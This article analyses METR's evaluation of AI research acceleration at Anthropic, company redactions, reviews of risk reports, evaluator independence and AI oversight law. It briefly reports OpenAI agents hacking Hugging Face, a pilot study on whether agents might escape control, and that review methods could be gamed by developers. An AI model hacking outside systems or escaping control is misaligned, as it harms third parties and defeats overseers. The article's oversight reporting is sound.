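METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's report. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on agreed topics, which excluded particularly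 sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to share.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, with a good deal of uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

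Access to internal models seems to have changed the conclusion about the pace of AI progress. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a single jump hard to believe. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

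The staff surveys were less helpful. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a doubling in the company's overall progress, unless most of the time saved on individual tasks doesn't lead to better models sooner. It seems at least as likely that people are bad at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. METR called these reports challenging to interpret, and an evaluator who had only the surveys could have been badly misled.

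METR clearly learned a lot in eleven weeks, but even with all this access it found Anthropic hard to understand. It saw no obstacle likely to stop further progress within a year, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it would probably have been surprised again with more time. It may also have overestimated the acceleration, because the index favours tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

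### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the agreement let the company redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

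Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster too, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

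This argument is serious because a list of methods that speed up AI research could help other companies, whereas pollution readings from a factory in Gujarat don't help other factories pollute. But it also means that the case for hiding evidence about how AI speeds up research gets stronger as the evidence gets more worrying, so the public will tend to see less of the evidence it has most reason to examine.

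Cotra had argued six weeks earlier that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only a verdict. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. They could also tell careful evaluators from friendly ones, which is otherwise very hard. Cotra admits that complete openness isn't possible, and that METR had withheld the prompts it used in an earlier investigation.

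METR itself said that the report on Anthropic did not meet this standard. The public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

Redactions don't always do this much damage. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The study was about whether agents might escape control, a subject that reveals less about how to build a better model.

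### Checking the company's own account

On the same day as its main report, METR published a review of the public version of Anthropic's August report on the risks of automated research. METR had also read the private version, and the two left different impressions.

In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

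Although the public statement wasn't false, a reader would have assumed from it that Anthropic knew which side of the line it was on, when the company wasn't sure. A difference of 0.03 is too small to settle the question when the uncertainty is several tenths. Nobody could have spotted the problem from the public version alone.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it disagreed about the warning signs, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

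METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

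Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR wrote an updated review to match. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers could still see what Anthropic had first submitted. If a reviewer publishes only the updated review, the public can easily miss the problems that the reviewer found and the company then fixed.

These reviews are better evidence of METR's independence than the headline finding about speed. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news that the pace of its research had doubled may have attracted some readers, even if it alarmed others. The company's benefit from METR's criticism of its risk reports is harder to see. METR doesn't always find fault, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly.

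### Who gets the last word?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible with some evaluators.

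Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it didn't ask to approve whole reports and normally only redacted confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. What an evaluator can publish under such a contract depends largely on how broadly the company defines "confidential", because the same facts often make a model both valuable and risky.

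A company can influence an outside report in subtler ways than redaction. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, outside researchers wrote a report on the incident. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data. The researchers insisted that the main conclusions stayed the same. They may well be right, but readers often remember a report's emphasis better than its conclusions, and they wouldn't learn from a note about redactions that the emphasis had changed.

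### The risk of letting people in

Companies do have reasons to be cautious. A tester who has seen a company's methods could take them to a rival, even unintentionally. Thieves could also steal a company's information from a tester's computers. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key from METR and used it to run up a large bill on public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

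These incidents did little harm, and AI companies have had security failures too. But METR now holds much more valuable secrets than it did in the spring, so the next attempt could do more harm.

Some of the precautions under discussion would make testing worse. Reuters reports that companies have considered having their own employees watch the outside teams, and barring people placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff will probably say less in an interview if a colleague is sitting in. A small organisation with few experts would also struggle to repeat a study of four companies in a month if each expert could work at only one company at a time.

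### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Companies that sign agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signing is voluntary, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026. It can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which is closer to Ofsted's powers than anything in the American laws.

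Neither California's Senate Bill 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, as signed, requires developers to give outside evaluators access. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report how far they involved outside evaluators, but a company could comply by reporting that it involved none. The New York law, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

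A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed making outside testing more like a licensed profession. The state would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. A licence alone wouldn't make those bodies strict, since Gujarat's auditors were lax even though they were licensed.

In September 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI among the signatories. The accord does not clearly explain how the evaluations should work. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection against retaliation.

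Anthropic compares METR's new role to that of the supervisors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and American banking law gives them a right to its records. METR has only the access that Anthropic agreed to give it. Congress can demand more, and thezvi suggests that it subpoena the company for the full report.

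### How independent are they now?

Outside testers come closest to independence from developers in their funding. Governments pay for the two public institutes, and donors pay for METR. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's reliance on free access is in slight tension with the operational condition, because it couldn't do most of its present work without some company's cooperation.

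Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. Gujarat's auditors were more honest when the factories didn't choose them. Nobody has run that experiment on AI evaluators, and METR's reviews suggest that an evaluator can be quite critical of the company that invited it. But METR has donors and a reputation to protect. A new commercial firm hoping for a second contract is in a weaker position, and Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators of that kind.

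The right to publish has clearly improved, at least for METR, which can now publish without permission and complain openly about redactions. The new terms allow only narrowly defined redactions, whereas the terms for the acceleration study allowed redaction of anything non-public. It isn't yet clear how much difference this will make, because the embedded team started work only in October.

Almost nobody can check the evaluators' work. A second team would need the same confidential records, and no company is known to have let another team repeat METR's analysis. Evaluators also depend on the company to give them a fair selection of those records. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

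According to NDTV, METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. The lack of customer data matters a good deal for judging how the model behaves outside tests. METR can question staff and read internal documents, but unless Anthropic makes an exception, it can't draw its own random sample of customers' conversations and see what the model did in them.
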